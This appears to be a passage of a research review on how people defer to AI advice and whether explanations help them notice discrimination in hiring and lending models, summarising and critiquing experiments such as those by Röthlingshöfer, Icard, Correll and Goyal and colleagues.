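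The Dutch results and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) together suggest that people defer to advice in general rather than to AI in particular. The 2026 study compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public, all of whom could change their judgement after receiving advice. The cadets switched at nearly the same rate after advice from an AI (0.065) as after advice from a human (0.061), and responded to the adviser's confidence rather than its type. The public switched more often than the cadets, again with no significant difference between AI and human advice.

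### When the AI contradicts a first guess

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues studied both influences in an experiment on self-diagnosis. Each of 81 participants read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, that agreed with their choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four. Afterwards they chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

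| | AI agreed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to decide | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The recommendations came in either a human-like or a machine-like voice, and this made no detectable difference.

The researchers acknowledge that deference could explain why people changed their diagnosis. Any willingness to listen to the AI would produce more changes after disagreement than after agreement, whereas confirmation bias would make changes after disagreement rarer. The main evidence for the bias is therefore the lopsided change in confidence. The researchers argue that people who were only deferring to the AI would have changed their confidence by similar amounts in both directions.

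However, the average of −0.09 combines people who were rating different diagnoses. Those who kept their first choice became 0.36 points less confident in it. Those who switched to the AI's choice were 0.24 points more confident in it than they had been in their first choice.

Bayes' rule can produce a similar pattern without bias. Suppose someone gives her first choice of diagnosis a 60% chance and the other two 20% each. She thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and picks each wrong answer 10% of the time. If it agrees with her, her confidence should rise to 92%. If it contradicts her, she should switch to its diagnosis, with a confidence of 67%. Her confidence rises by 32 points after agreement and by seven after disagreement, when it rises because she is now rating a different diagnosis.

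The confidence changes among participants who kept their diagnosis when the AI disagreed are better evidence of bias, since they lost much less confidence than participants gained when the AI agreed. But those who kept their diagnosis were probably the people who trusted the AI least or had been surest to begin with. A fair test would compare their loss with the confidence the same people gained when the AI agreed, in cases where they had been equally sure. The longer decision times are also weak evidence, because a new diagnosis gives people more to think about.

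The experiment shows that an AI can change a layperson's mind nearly half the time, and can make people surer of a diagnosis simply by agreeing with it. It did not measure how often people accepted faulty advice, because nobody scored the answers as right or wrong. The researchers wrote the cases from an artificial dataset and did not check them with doctors.

An earlier experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, described by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, addresses the question more directly. Pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. When an AI's estimate matched a pathologist's own mistake, it reinforced the mistake, an effect the researchers called false confirmation. Surprisingly, time pressure weakened this effect. Kappes and colleagues found a clearer asymmetry when the advice came from other people. Participants took account of how strongly a partner held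 an opinion when it agreed with theirs, but not when it disagreed.

### When a surprising suggestion makes people look for reasons

When a recommendation conflicts with people's beliefs, they might check it or dismiss it at once. Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026), in *Sensemaking and AI*, investigated what determines which they do, using puzzles in which people had to complete a number sequence.

The first three puzzles taught participants to expect numbers that kept rising. After the third, the researchers told a randomly chosen half that their answer was wrong. On the fourth puzzle, some participants could see a suggestion from an AI that was supposedly right 70% of the time. The suggested sequence, 4, 12, 40, 28, 36, broke the expected pattern. The analysis covers 193 people, of whom 93 saw the suggestion.

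People who thought their previous answer was right had about 5.5 times the odds of dismissing the suggestion without trying to understand it. Those who thought they had just failed had about three times the odds of accepting it. They were also more likely to try to work out its logic before rejecting it. Confidence therefore made people less likely to let the AI change their beliefs, much as it did for the property experts.

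The change after a failure may be quite rational. If we assume that either the person's answer or the AI's is correct, someone who is 90% sure of her own answer should still be 79% sure after an AI with 70% accuracy disagrees. If a recent failure has lowered her starting confidence to 60%, the same disagreement should leave her only 39% sure, so she should accept the AI's suggestion. In this experiment, though, the failure was staged, so she would be giving up a sound method because of misleading feedback.

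Only three of the 27 people who accepted the AI's suggestion could explain it, even though participants had learned that an unexplained answer would halve their bonus. To find out why, the researchers had 50 students think aloud as they worked. Students who had supposedly failed spent an average of 106 seconds looking for a logic behind the suggestion, compared with 41 seconds for the others.

Seven of the 11 students who accepted the suggestion spent all their remaining time trying to justify it instead of looking for another answer. One described being "obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution". Their search was biased towards the AI's answer rather than their own. A recruiter who has lost faith in her judgement could search a résumé in the same way for anything that might justify the AI's low score. She would be unlikely to find the fault in the recommendation, even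 if she checked it carefully.

In a final experiment, di Prisco and Dello Russo tested a suggestion that was wrong. They told all 163 participants that they had failed the third puzzle, then varied the suggestion for the fourth. An answer counted as correct if it followed any valid pattern.

| AI's suggestion | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Valid, and continued the expected pattern | 90% |
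| Valid, but broke the expected pattern | 100% |
| Wrong, and broke the expected pattern | 65% |

The wrong suggestion reduced correct answers by about 25 percentage points, so many people accepted a faulty recommendation that did not fit their beliefs. Because everyone had supposedly failed the previous puzzle, the experiment cannot show whether more confident people would have resisted it. When the suggestion was valid, people accepted it more often if it continued the expected pattern, so fit still seemed to matter. The experiment did not directly test whether a fault is harder to catch when it fits what people already believe, because nobody received a wrong suggestion that kept rising as expected.

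## Which causes of a recommendation do users notice, and which do they overlook?

When an outcome needs several causes at once, people tend to name the unusual one and pass over the ordinary ones. Experiments on everyday events support this well. This tendency could make discrimination harder to spot, because a person's sex is often one of the ordinary causes, but there is little direct evidence of this among people using AI. In the most relevant experiment, a model used only race and gender, and none of the 83 participants fully worked this out.

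### Why people name the match and not the oxygen

A forest fire needs a match, dry wood and oxygen, yet people say the match caused it. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought the real cause was the whole set of conditions, so there was no philosophical basis for singling out one of them. The philosopher David Lewis said he had nothing to say about such "invidious discrimination" between causes. But people make similar choices, so psychologists have looked for the principle behind them.

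*Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (Hilton and Slugoski, 1986) proposes that people explain an event by comparing it with a normal case and picking out a condition that differs. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research on how people explain things, illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The explosion required both faulty seals and oxygen in the air. There is oxygen at every launch, but most shuttles don't have faulty seals, so the seals seem the better explanation.

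"Unusual" here describes the cause of a recommendation, not whether the recommendation is abnormal. An applicant's career gap may be unusual even when the system is right to reject him. If a system marks women down every day, its discriminatory recommendations are common, but each one is still abnormal.

A cause can also stand out because it breaks a rule. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) discusses a story about a university department where administrative assistants are allowed to take pens from the receptionist's desk but professors are not, though both usually do. One day an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left when she needs one. Readers agreed that the professor had caused the problem, with an average rating of 5.2 on a seven-point scale, and disagreed that the assistant had. In a later version, described in *Normality and actual causal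 strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017), professors always took pens and assistants never did. Readers still tended to blame the professor, even though the assistant's behaviour was now the unusual one.

Hitchcock and Knobe argue that this selectiveness is useful because it picks out what someone should change next time. A student who failed a test would have avoided the bad mark if a lion had eaten her teacher, but she will learn more by thinking about how much she drank the night before. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) makes the related argument that when an outcome needed two causes, a speaker who doesn't know what the listener has to decide should generally mention the less common one.

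The most useful cause of an AI recommendation to identify depends on who is asking. Suppose a hiring system rejects an applicant because she is a woman with a career gap. She can't do much about her sex, but she might avoid another gap. The company can stop the system from using sex. A recruiter who thinks about the decision from the applicant's side will probably name the gap, which is a true cause, and may never consider her sex, which is the cause the company ought to remove.

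Miller describes two other habits that could have the same effect. People prefer to explain things by inherent features they can see. For example, they say spiders are frightening because of their legs, and seldom mention their own parents' fear of them, although such fears run in families. Miller compares this to correspondence bias. A recruiter can see an applicant's résumé but not the past hiring decisions the system learned from, so she is likely to look for the cause of a recommendation in the résumé.

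People also trace an outcome back to a deliberate act if they know of one. They might say that poison in a meal killed someone, but if they learn that a murderer put it there, they name the murderer. When a model has picked up a preference for men from old data, there may be no such act. The recruiter could then attribute the recommendation to whatever looks odd about the applicant. This is an extrapolation, because participants in these studies were not explaining a computer's decisions.

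### A formula for the strength of a cause

Icard and colleagues turned the preference for unusual causes into a formula. They suggest that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives, and that normal alternatives come to mind more often. When people imagine that the cause was absent, they check whether the outcome would still have happened. When they imagine that it was present, they check whether it would have produced the outcome even if other conditions had been different. The strength of the cause is

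strength = P(absent) × necessity + P(present) × sufficiency.

P(present) measures how normal the cause is, which depends on how common it is and whether it follows the rules. Necessity is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given everything else that happened, and 0 if it would have happened anyway. Sufficiency is the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome if the other conditions were allowed to vary.

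If an outcome needs two causes, each has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency equal to the probability that the other is present. A rare cause scores highly because the probability that it is absent is high, which puts most of the weight on its necessity.

The ranking reverses if either cause would have been enough on its own. Neither was necessary, because the other would have produced the outcome anyway, and each has a sufficiency of 1. Each cause's strength then equals the probability that it is present, P(present), so the rarer cause is weaker.

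Researchers already knew that people favour the unusual cause when both causes are needed. Icard and colleagues ran two experiments to test a new prediction, that this preference reverses when either cause is enough. In one story, Billy and Suzy are in a room with a motion detector. Some participants read that the detector goes off only if two people are there, and others read that one person is enough. The story also varied whether Billy had permission to be there. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy had set off the detector. Other stories had the same structure, and the second experiment varied how likely an event was instead of whether someone broke a rule.

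| The cause that participants rated | Both causes needed | Either cause enough |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Followed the rules | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Was unlikely | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Was likely | 4.58 | 4.67 |

After excluding people who misremembered the story, the researchers analysed responses from 426 people in the first experiment and 370 in the second. All four differences between normal and unusual causes are statistically significant and in the direction the formula predicts.

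The reversal also counts against the simpler explanation that people call someone a cause because they want to blame them. Billy is just as much in the wrong when one person is enough to set off the detector, but in that case people rated him as *less* of a cause than if he had followed the rules. Blame may still play some part. Breaking a rule raised the ratings less when the outcome was good, perhaps because people were reluctant to give a rule-breaker credit.

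The formula also predicts that when an outcome needs both causes, it matters more whether one is unusual if the other is unusual too. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in much larger samples, with 1,000 people judging moral rules and 3,000 judging whether things worked as they should.

### A rule that rejects women with career gaps

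The following example is an illustration of the formula and not an experimental result. A system rejects applicants who are women and have a career gap, and accepts everyone else. Half of the applicants are women, a tenth have gaps, and gaps are equally common among men and women. When the system rejects a woman with a gap, the strength of each cause is

gap: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

sex: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

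Changing either condition would have saved her application. But the gap scores much higher because it is rarer, so the formula predicts that people will name the gap and overlook the discriminatory condition. The scores are not percentages of people who would name each cause. Icard and colleagues tested whether people rate a cause differently when it is unusual. They did not ask anyone to compare two causes of the same outcome, or test whether the ratings match particular values.

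Even without any cognitive bias, the recruiter may miss the discrimination because few applicants provide the comparison that would reveal it. According to Miller, people usually explain an outcome by contrasting it with another case. If the recruiter compares the rejected woman with women who have no gap, the difference is the gap. To see that sex mattered, the recruiter has to compare the woman with men who have gaps. Of every 1,000 applicants, 450 are women without gaps and only 50 are men with them, a ratio of nine to one.

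Group totals would not necessarily help either. The system accepts 90% of women and 100% of men, a ratio of 0.9. The usual warning applies only to ratios below 0.8, so it would not apply here, even though everyone the system rejected is a woman.

The prediction depends on who applies and on the rule. For an engineering job where a tenth of applicants are women and 30% have gaps, sex would score 0.93 and the gap 0.73, so people should notice sex more. If the system instead rejected anyone who was a woman *or* had a gap, then with the original applicants, sex would score 0.5 and the gap 0.1 for a woman with both. Discrimination should therefore be hardest to notice when it affects a large group and occurs only in combination with something rare.

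An important objection to applying the formula this way is that it leaves out the cause that breaks a rule, which is the system's use of sex. It treats only the applicant's sex and her gap as candidate causes, and neither breaks a rule. The pen story suggests that people readily name a cause that breaks a rule, even when it is common, so someone who knows that the system counts sex might name that first. The example better fits a recruiter who knows that the applicant would have succeeded as a man or without the gap, but hasn't thought about the system's rule behind both facts.

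Researchers could test this fairly easily by telling people the rule, varying the share of women among the applicants, and asking why the system rejected a particular woman. If the illustration is right, fewer people should mention her sex as the share of women rises.

### A model that used only race and gender

In real use, people have to discover a system's rule before they can choose between its conditions. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested whether people could discover the rule. The researchers built a model from the records of about 20,000 candidates for the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass.

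The model was 93.7% accurate, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been more accurate, because 94.8% of the candidates had passed. The two approaches differ only in that the model marked Black men as failures, so most of the men it marked as failures must have passed.

Each of the 83 participants looked at eight candidates, saw the model's prediction for each, and judged whether the candidate would pass. The researchers varied how much they displayed:

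- 28 people saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model.
- 27 people also saw figures on the model's accuracy.
- 28 people saw all of this, along with charts of how the candidate compared with others and short profiles of three similar candidates.

The added information was accurate, but it didn't help participants judge whether the model was fair, and some of it was misleading. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results, not the model's predictions, so a participant could see that a similar Black man had passed without learning that the model would have predicted that he would fail. The charts covered grades and other features that the model ignored, which implied that it had used them.

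People who saw all the information agreed with the model on 82.6% of the candidates, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also had a higher rate of over-reliance (89.3% against 75.3%) and trusted the model more than the group with the least information did.

The effect of irrelevant information on perceived fairness was less clear than its effect on how much people followed the model. On a seven-point scale, the group with the least information rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9, while both of the other groups rated it at 4.8, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.035). Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. Correll and colleagues conclude that irrelevant information makes a discriminatory model look fairer, but one significant result out of four only modestly supports this.

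In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people in the group with the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. The model used only race and gender, but none of the 83 participants identified this. Three, one in each group, were partly correct, for example by naming race together with family income, which the model did not use. Some participants saw no such problem, and one wrote, "It's fair in that it has no racial or gender bias."

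One participant, a law student, called the model unfair because grades, test scores and class rank can't fully predict who will pass, but the model had used none of these. The student noticed that something was wrong and blamed features that a well-designed model would have used. An overseer who made the same mistake might ask the developers to give less weight to grades, which would not reduce the discrimination.

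This experiment is weaker evidence about causal selection than it may seem. The model predicted failure only when race and gender combined, and people tend to name the rarer cause when an outcome requires both. If half of the candidates were men and a tenth were Black, race would score 0.95 and gender 0.55. But participants never learned the rule, and they had only eight candidates to work it out from, who also differed in grades, rank and income. They may have failed because they had too little evidence, rather than because they focused on the wrong part of it.

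Correll and colleagues also did not test a fair model for comparison. Some of the 12 people who mentioned race or gender may have done so only because the profiles listed them, and might have said the same about a fair model. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the extra information made people worse at telling a fair model from an unfair one or just less willing to object to either.

### Irrelevant features that people don't mind

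People may also notice that a system relies on an irrelevant feature but not consider this a fault. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, along with a simulated AI's decision on whether each situation was dangerous. To explain each decision, the AI displayed five other photographs that it supposedly treated as similar. Features the AI relied on stayed the same in all five, while other features varied.

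The person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced and what they were doing were all relevant to danger. The fourth feature, the background, was irrelevant because all the photographs came from the same testing facility and the backgrounds differed only in appearance. An AI that relies on the background may fail when the same danger appears somewhere else. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how well the AI had done its job.

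| Feature | Same in all five photographs | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants valued consistency in the relevant features, most of all in distance. They should have rated the AI lower when the background stayed the same, but they rated it slightly higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. The average was not small because opposing preferences cancelled out, since 40 of the 59 participants rated same and varied backgrounds less than five points apart. Another 14 preferred the same background, and only five preferred it to vary.

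When the AI was inconsistent about distance, participants gave it higher ratings if the background stayed the same. This combination should worry an overseer most, because it suggests that the AI uses the background instead of the person's distance from the tracks.

Participants should have known that repetition could be a bad sign, because a video they watched before starting explained that examples can be too similar, which raises doubts about whether the AI will recognise other images. The repetition in the study was also easy to see. In real systems it would be subtler, for instance if all the examples were taken in rural areas or on sunny days.

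Müller and Klausing suggest that participants answered an easier question than the one they faced. They may have judged which features matter for danger rather than which features the AI had used, and so ignored the background. This would explain why participants were indifferent to the background overall, but not why they preferred a repeated background when the distance varied. Perhaps participants wanted the AI to get at least something right.

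The ratings cannot show whether participants noticed that the AI relied on the background, because nobody asked them which features the AI had used. Some may have missed the repetition, and others may have seen it and thought it harmless. The participants were also novices, and railway safety experts might have been stricter.

A recruiter could make a similar mistake if a system explained a recommendation by showing her five successful employees who resembled the candidate, all of them men. She might check that they had the right experience and ignore their sex because she knows it is irrelevant to the job. She would be right about the job, but the system may still have used sex to make its recommendation.

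### Mistaking the model's causes for the world's

A feature can affect a model's prediction without affecting the real outcome. Suppose that well-paid people often have expensive haircuts. A model that predicts salaries could use haircuts as an input, and changing that input would change its prediction, but getting an expensive haircut would not raise anyone's salary. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) explains that counterfactual explanations describe associations a model has learned from its training data, which are not guaranteed to match real causes.

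In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people confuse what would change an AI's prediction with what would change the real outcome. They asked 93 people to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group was told that an AI had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group was told this too and saw a counterfactual explanation for each of nine features, such as that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

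For each feature, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would expect people who had it to earn more. They also rated how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. The first rating is about prediction and the second is about causes. A penthouse flat, for example, suggests that someone earns a lot but is a poor way to raise their salary.

People who had read the explanations recommended the features more strongly than either of the other groups. However, their expectations of how well the features would predict salary were not detectably higher than those of people who had seen only the AI's prediction. The explanations apparently made the features look more like causes, but not like better predictors. The explanations had no clear effect for an advanced degree or a change of sector, which most people already thought would raise Tom's pay.

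Participants' recommendations measure their beliefs about causes only indirectly. Buying a plant costs little, so a participant might have suggested it on the off chance that it would work. The effect was also fairly small, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people. To test a remedy, this experiment had half of the participants read a note that correlation does not imply causation. For those who saw counterfactual explanations, the note added that these too described only correlations, and it lowered their recommendations to about the level of people who had seen the prediction without explanations.

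In hiring, this confusion could make a faulty recommendation look justified. The statement "The system would have recommended her if she had had no career gap" describes the system. A recruiter who takes it to mean that career gaps make people worse at the job has a reason to accept the rejection, and perhaps to distrust the next applicant with a gap. Similarly, the AI's explanations changed how much the property experts in Bauer and colleagues' study thought a feature added to the price of a flat.

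Training in statistics doesn't reliably prevent the mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a technical review of feature-based explanations, lists causal claims from published research. Some papers, for example, treated a feature's importance to the model as its importance to the outcome the model predicted. Standard methods don't support that conclusion without strong extra assumptions about how the data were generated.

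Users can also draw conclusions about the model that its explanation does not support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants saw how much a model relied on each feature overall. They understood this well, but many also inferred whether a feature had counted for or against a particular case, which the display did not show. A recruiter who sees "career gap" ranked near the top might assume that it hurt a particular applicant, when it could have made no difference or even helped.

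An explanation can also lead people to give one cause too much weight. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) call this "causal overattribution" in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*. They studied counsellors at a public employment service who used a model to predict which jobseekers risked long-term unemployment. Some of the counsellors also saw feature-based explanations. They argue that if a feature's displayed effect conflicts with a counsellor's beliefs, that feature draws the counsellor's attention away from other relevant ones. The feature stands out only because of that conflict, so a counsellor with different beliefs might notice a different one.

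People sometimes judge a system's behaviour by whether it seems true to life. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), participants reviewed cases in which AI agents' simulated choices differed between demographic groups, and decided which cases deserved priority. They tended to treat the differences as claims about real people, setting aside those that seemed realistic and flagging those that seemed arbitrary. One participant objected to a racial difference because "some people are handy some arent but its not limited to race".

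That objection led to a sensible result, but people can also use the same reasoning to excuse discrimination. Eight participants used stereotypes to defend differences, and seven rejected differences because they contradicted familiar stereotypes. These are small numbers from written comments, so they don't show how common this reasoning is. Reviewers who reason this way will tend to let through discriminatory patterns that match their own stereotypes.

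## Do explanations help users recognise discrimination?

Explanations help people recognise discrimination when they show that a system used a protected feature, but there is little evidence that they help when it used a proxy. Recognising discrimination doesn't reliably lead to fairer decisions. In a lending experiment, explanations made people's decisions less fair to women even when more people noticed the bias. Warnings about the bias undid this harm, but people who had both explanations and warnings were no fairer than people who had neither.

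A recruiter who sees only a low score can't tell whether it came from the candidate's experience or sex. If the system also explains the score by showing what each feature contributed, the recruiter can reject any recommendation that depends on sex. This works only if the explanation reveals that sex affected the score, and the recruiter reads it, judges that sex should not count, and acts on that judgement.

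### Reading the explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants hardly looked at them. Participants predicted which university students would drop out, supposedly so that those students could get extra help. For each of 15 students, they made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was correct for 11 of the 15. The analysis covers 283 people, most of whom also saw an explanation, presented as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

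In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw the explanation did not do so. The figure probably overstates how often people skip explanations, because this was the easiest case and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Some people may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

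The time people took is better evidence. They spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a recruiter who did the same would look least carefully at a discriminatory recommendation that matched her own opinion. Confirmation bias could therefore stop an explanation from working before she starts to interpret it.

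Participants took about four times as long to make their final choice when they saw a text explanation as when they saw none, but the extra time did not necessarily make them better at judging the advice. Among participants with no AI experience, those who saw text switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. Those with AI experience were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, switching 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong. These subgroups were small, and the researchers compared them only descriptively.

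People may also avoid an explanation because of what it might reveal. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as lenders, using an AI's predictions of who would default. The 2,512 participants reviewed pairs of requests for $10,000 loans, with one borrower in each pair rated by the AI as low risk and the other as high risk, as Rand (2026) describes in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*. Participants could look at an explanation before choosing whether to follow the AI or override it by approving both loans.

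When explanations showed that the AI had marked borrowers down for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override it, even though following it was more profitable. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants tended to ask for the prediction and avoid the explanation.

Participants avoided the explanations less when Chan described them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. This suggests that participants were avoiding information about race and gender in particular, and not just skipping explanations they thought would not help them earn the bonus. Chan calls this avoidance wilful ignorance. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly has a similar reason not to open the explanation.

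A second experiment found a more innocent reason for skipping explanations. Participants undervalued them even when they would have complemented what participants already knew and made their decisions more accurate, apparently because participants did not consider beforehand how they would use the information.

### When the explanation shows gender, and when it shows a proxy

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared a model that used loan applicants' gender with one that used their university. The researchers added an invented gender or university to each applicant's real loan record. Some of the universities were women's colleges, which made university a proxy for gender. The 350 participants, all in the United States, saw the applicants' gender or university, depending on which model they worked with.

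Each participant first judged whether ten applicants, five women and five men, would repay on time. The AI predicted that two of the women and three of the men would. The researchers measured gender parity by dividing the share of women whom a participant expected to repay on time by the share of men. A value of 1 means equal treatment, and the AI's predictions scored 0.67. Some participants also saw a feature-based explanation, with a bar for each feature. The researchers had not yet mentioned fairness at this stage.

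The table shows how the answers of people who saw explanations differed from those of people who saw only predictions.

| | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's fairness between genders (1 to 5) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| People who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the AI | +33 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| Women expected to repay on time | −13 points | −7 points |
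| Men expected to repay on time | −4 points (not significant) | 0 points |
| Gender parity | −0.13 | −0.10 |

The first two rows measure recognition. Explanations improved recognition considerably when they displayed gender but had no detectable effect when they displayed a university. To recognise that the university was a proxy for gender, a participant had to know which universities were women's colleges and wonder why those names lowered the score. Some participants instead took the explanation as information about the university's quality. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

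People's general attitude to AI also affected their fairness ratings more when the bias was hidden. Those who trusted AI more at the start rated the model that used university as fairer, but their trust had no significant effect on ratings of the model that used gender. Confirmation bias would predict this, since ambiguous evidence leaves more room for existing beliefs. But people who distrust AI may object to any model, so the result doesn't show that they were better at detecting the proxy.

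More surprisingly, the last three rows of the table show that explanations made decisions less fair under both models, even though many more people recognised the unfairness when the model used gender. People still made fairer decisions than the AI alone, but by a smaller margin.

The two effects may have come from different people. Participants who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to predict that she would repay, or to choose the neutral answer. Others may have treated the bar for gender as useful information. One participant agreed with a favourable prediction for a man because, according to the AI, men were more likely to repay.

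The researchers' scoring may also have exaggerated the fall, because they counted a neutral answer as agreement with the AI. If an explanation made a participant uneasy enough to move from disagreeing with a "late" prediction about a woman to being neutral about it, the researchers would have counted that participant as following the bias.

Explanations also made decisions about four percentage points more accurate with the gender model and two points more accurate with the university model. But the researchers had assigned genders so that 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time, to imitate biased historical records, and their accuracy measure took this into account. A participant who became harder on women would therefore score as more accurate, and a bank that checked its loan officers only against such records would conclude that the explanations were working.

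### Why explained advice can be harder to reject

Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise an unfair prediction instead of challenging it. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues investigated whether explanations might also lead people to follow wrong advice by making the AI seem more competent or more responsible for the result.

Researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. About half of them also saw a feature-based explanation. The researchers tampered with the AI's input so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one in about one of the 12 cases.

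People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. In the statistical model, finding the AI more transparent was directly associated with following wrong advice less (−0.26). But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with following wrong advice more (+0.43 together). Overall, finding the AI more transparent was associated with following wrong advice slightly more (+0.17).

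Only the first link in this chain comes from random assignment. The rest are correlations between participants' ratings and their behaviour. Participants gave those ratings after the task, so their behaviour may have shaped the ratings. In the simple comparison between people with and without explanations, the correlation between seeing explanations and following wrong advice was only 0.105, which is too weak to rule out chance with 200 people.

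The study is therefore better evidence about who follows wrong advice than about whether explanations cause people to follow it. It also involved no discrimination, and most people have no moral objection to any feature of a car. The idea about responsibility still matters for discrimination, because a recruiter who thinks the system is responsible for a rejection has less reason to ask whether the rejection was fair.

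### Telling people about the bias

After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the model was biased. In a short text, they gave the shares of men and women the model had predicted would repay, and said that gender parity should be at least 80%. Some participants who worked with the university model also saw a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men. The others read only a general note about proxies, which used postcodes and race as an example. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

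For people who worked with the university model, the table shows the changes from the first ten applicants to the second.

| What people learned | Saw explanations? | Fairness rating | Gender parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model was biased | No | −0.21 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |
| The model was biased, and which universities were linked to gender | No | −0.42 | +0.06 (not significant) |
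| The model was biased | Yes | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| The model was biased, and which universities were linked to gender | Yes | −0.66 | +0.16 |

Without explanations, people rated the model as significantly less fair only after they learned about the link between university and gender, and even then their decisions did not clearly change. They knew that the model penalised women's colleges in general, but could not see how much this had affected a given applicant. With explanations, they could see this effect and became more willing to overrule a "late" prediction for a woman.

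When the model used gender openly, the warning did not significantly change fairness ratings, but among people with explanations it raised the share of women expected to repay by eight percentage points. Gender parity also rose by 0.09, but this increase was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

These gains mostly cancelled out the harm that explanations had done. Goyal and colleagues also found that people who had both explanations and warnings recognised the unfairness better than people who had neither, but gender parity differed between the two groups by no more than 0.03 in either direction, whichever model and warning they had. The results therefore give no reason to add explanations if the goal is fair decisions, but the warnings are worth adding to a system that already has explanations.

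Even these gains may not come from better recognition. The warning included an instruction to meet the 80% standard, so participants could have raised the share of women they accepted without identifying any particular prediction as unfair. No group judged the second ten applicants without a warning, so practice could also have contributed to the changes, although it would not easily explain why parity rose mainly among people with explanations.

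The written answers show that the information was hard to use. One participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but did not "know how to discern that from these charts". Some who had seen the chart of universities struggled to remember it. Others recognised the bias and accepted it. One assumed that the unequal treatment reflected a real difference, writing that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

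### Judging a system by the words it highlights

A clear explanation can still lead people to the wrong conclusion, because a system whose explanations mention a protected feature isn't always unfair. For example, a hiring system might use sex to avoid penalising women for parental leave. Its explanations would mention sex, while those of a system that penalised every career gap would mention only the gap, which looks less suspicious.

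Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, separated what an explanation shows from how biased the recommendations are. They asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, eight of which were right. The other six followed gender stereotypes, with the AI labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

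One group saw only the recommendations. For a second group, the display highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". For a third, it highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "wife", and less obvious ones, such as "dance" and "engineering". The explanations were genuine, because the researchers had trained two models on different vocabularies and chosen biographies on which the models agreed.

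People whose explanations highlighted job-related words rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5, while those whose explanations highlighted gendered words rated it at 2.54. Both groups saw the same biased recommendations, so the difference in ratings came from the highlighted words. The job-related words gave people less reason to suspect bias. The charts of irrelevant grades in Correll and colleagues' study may have reassured people in a similar way.

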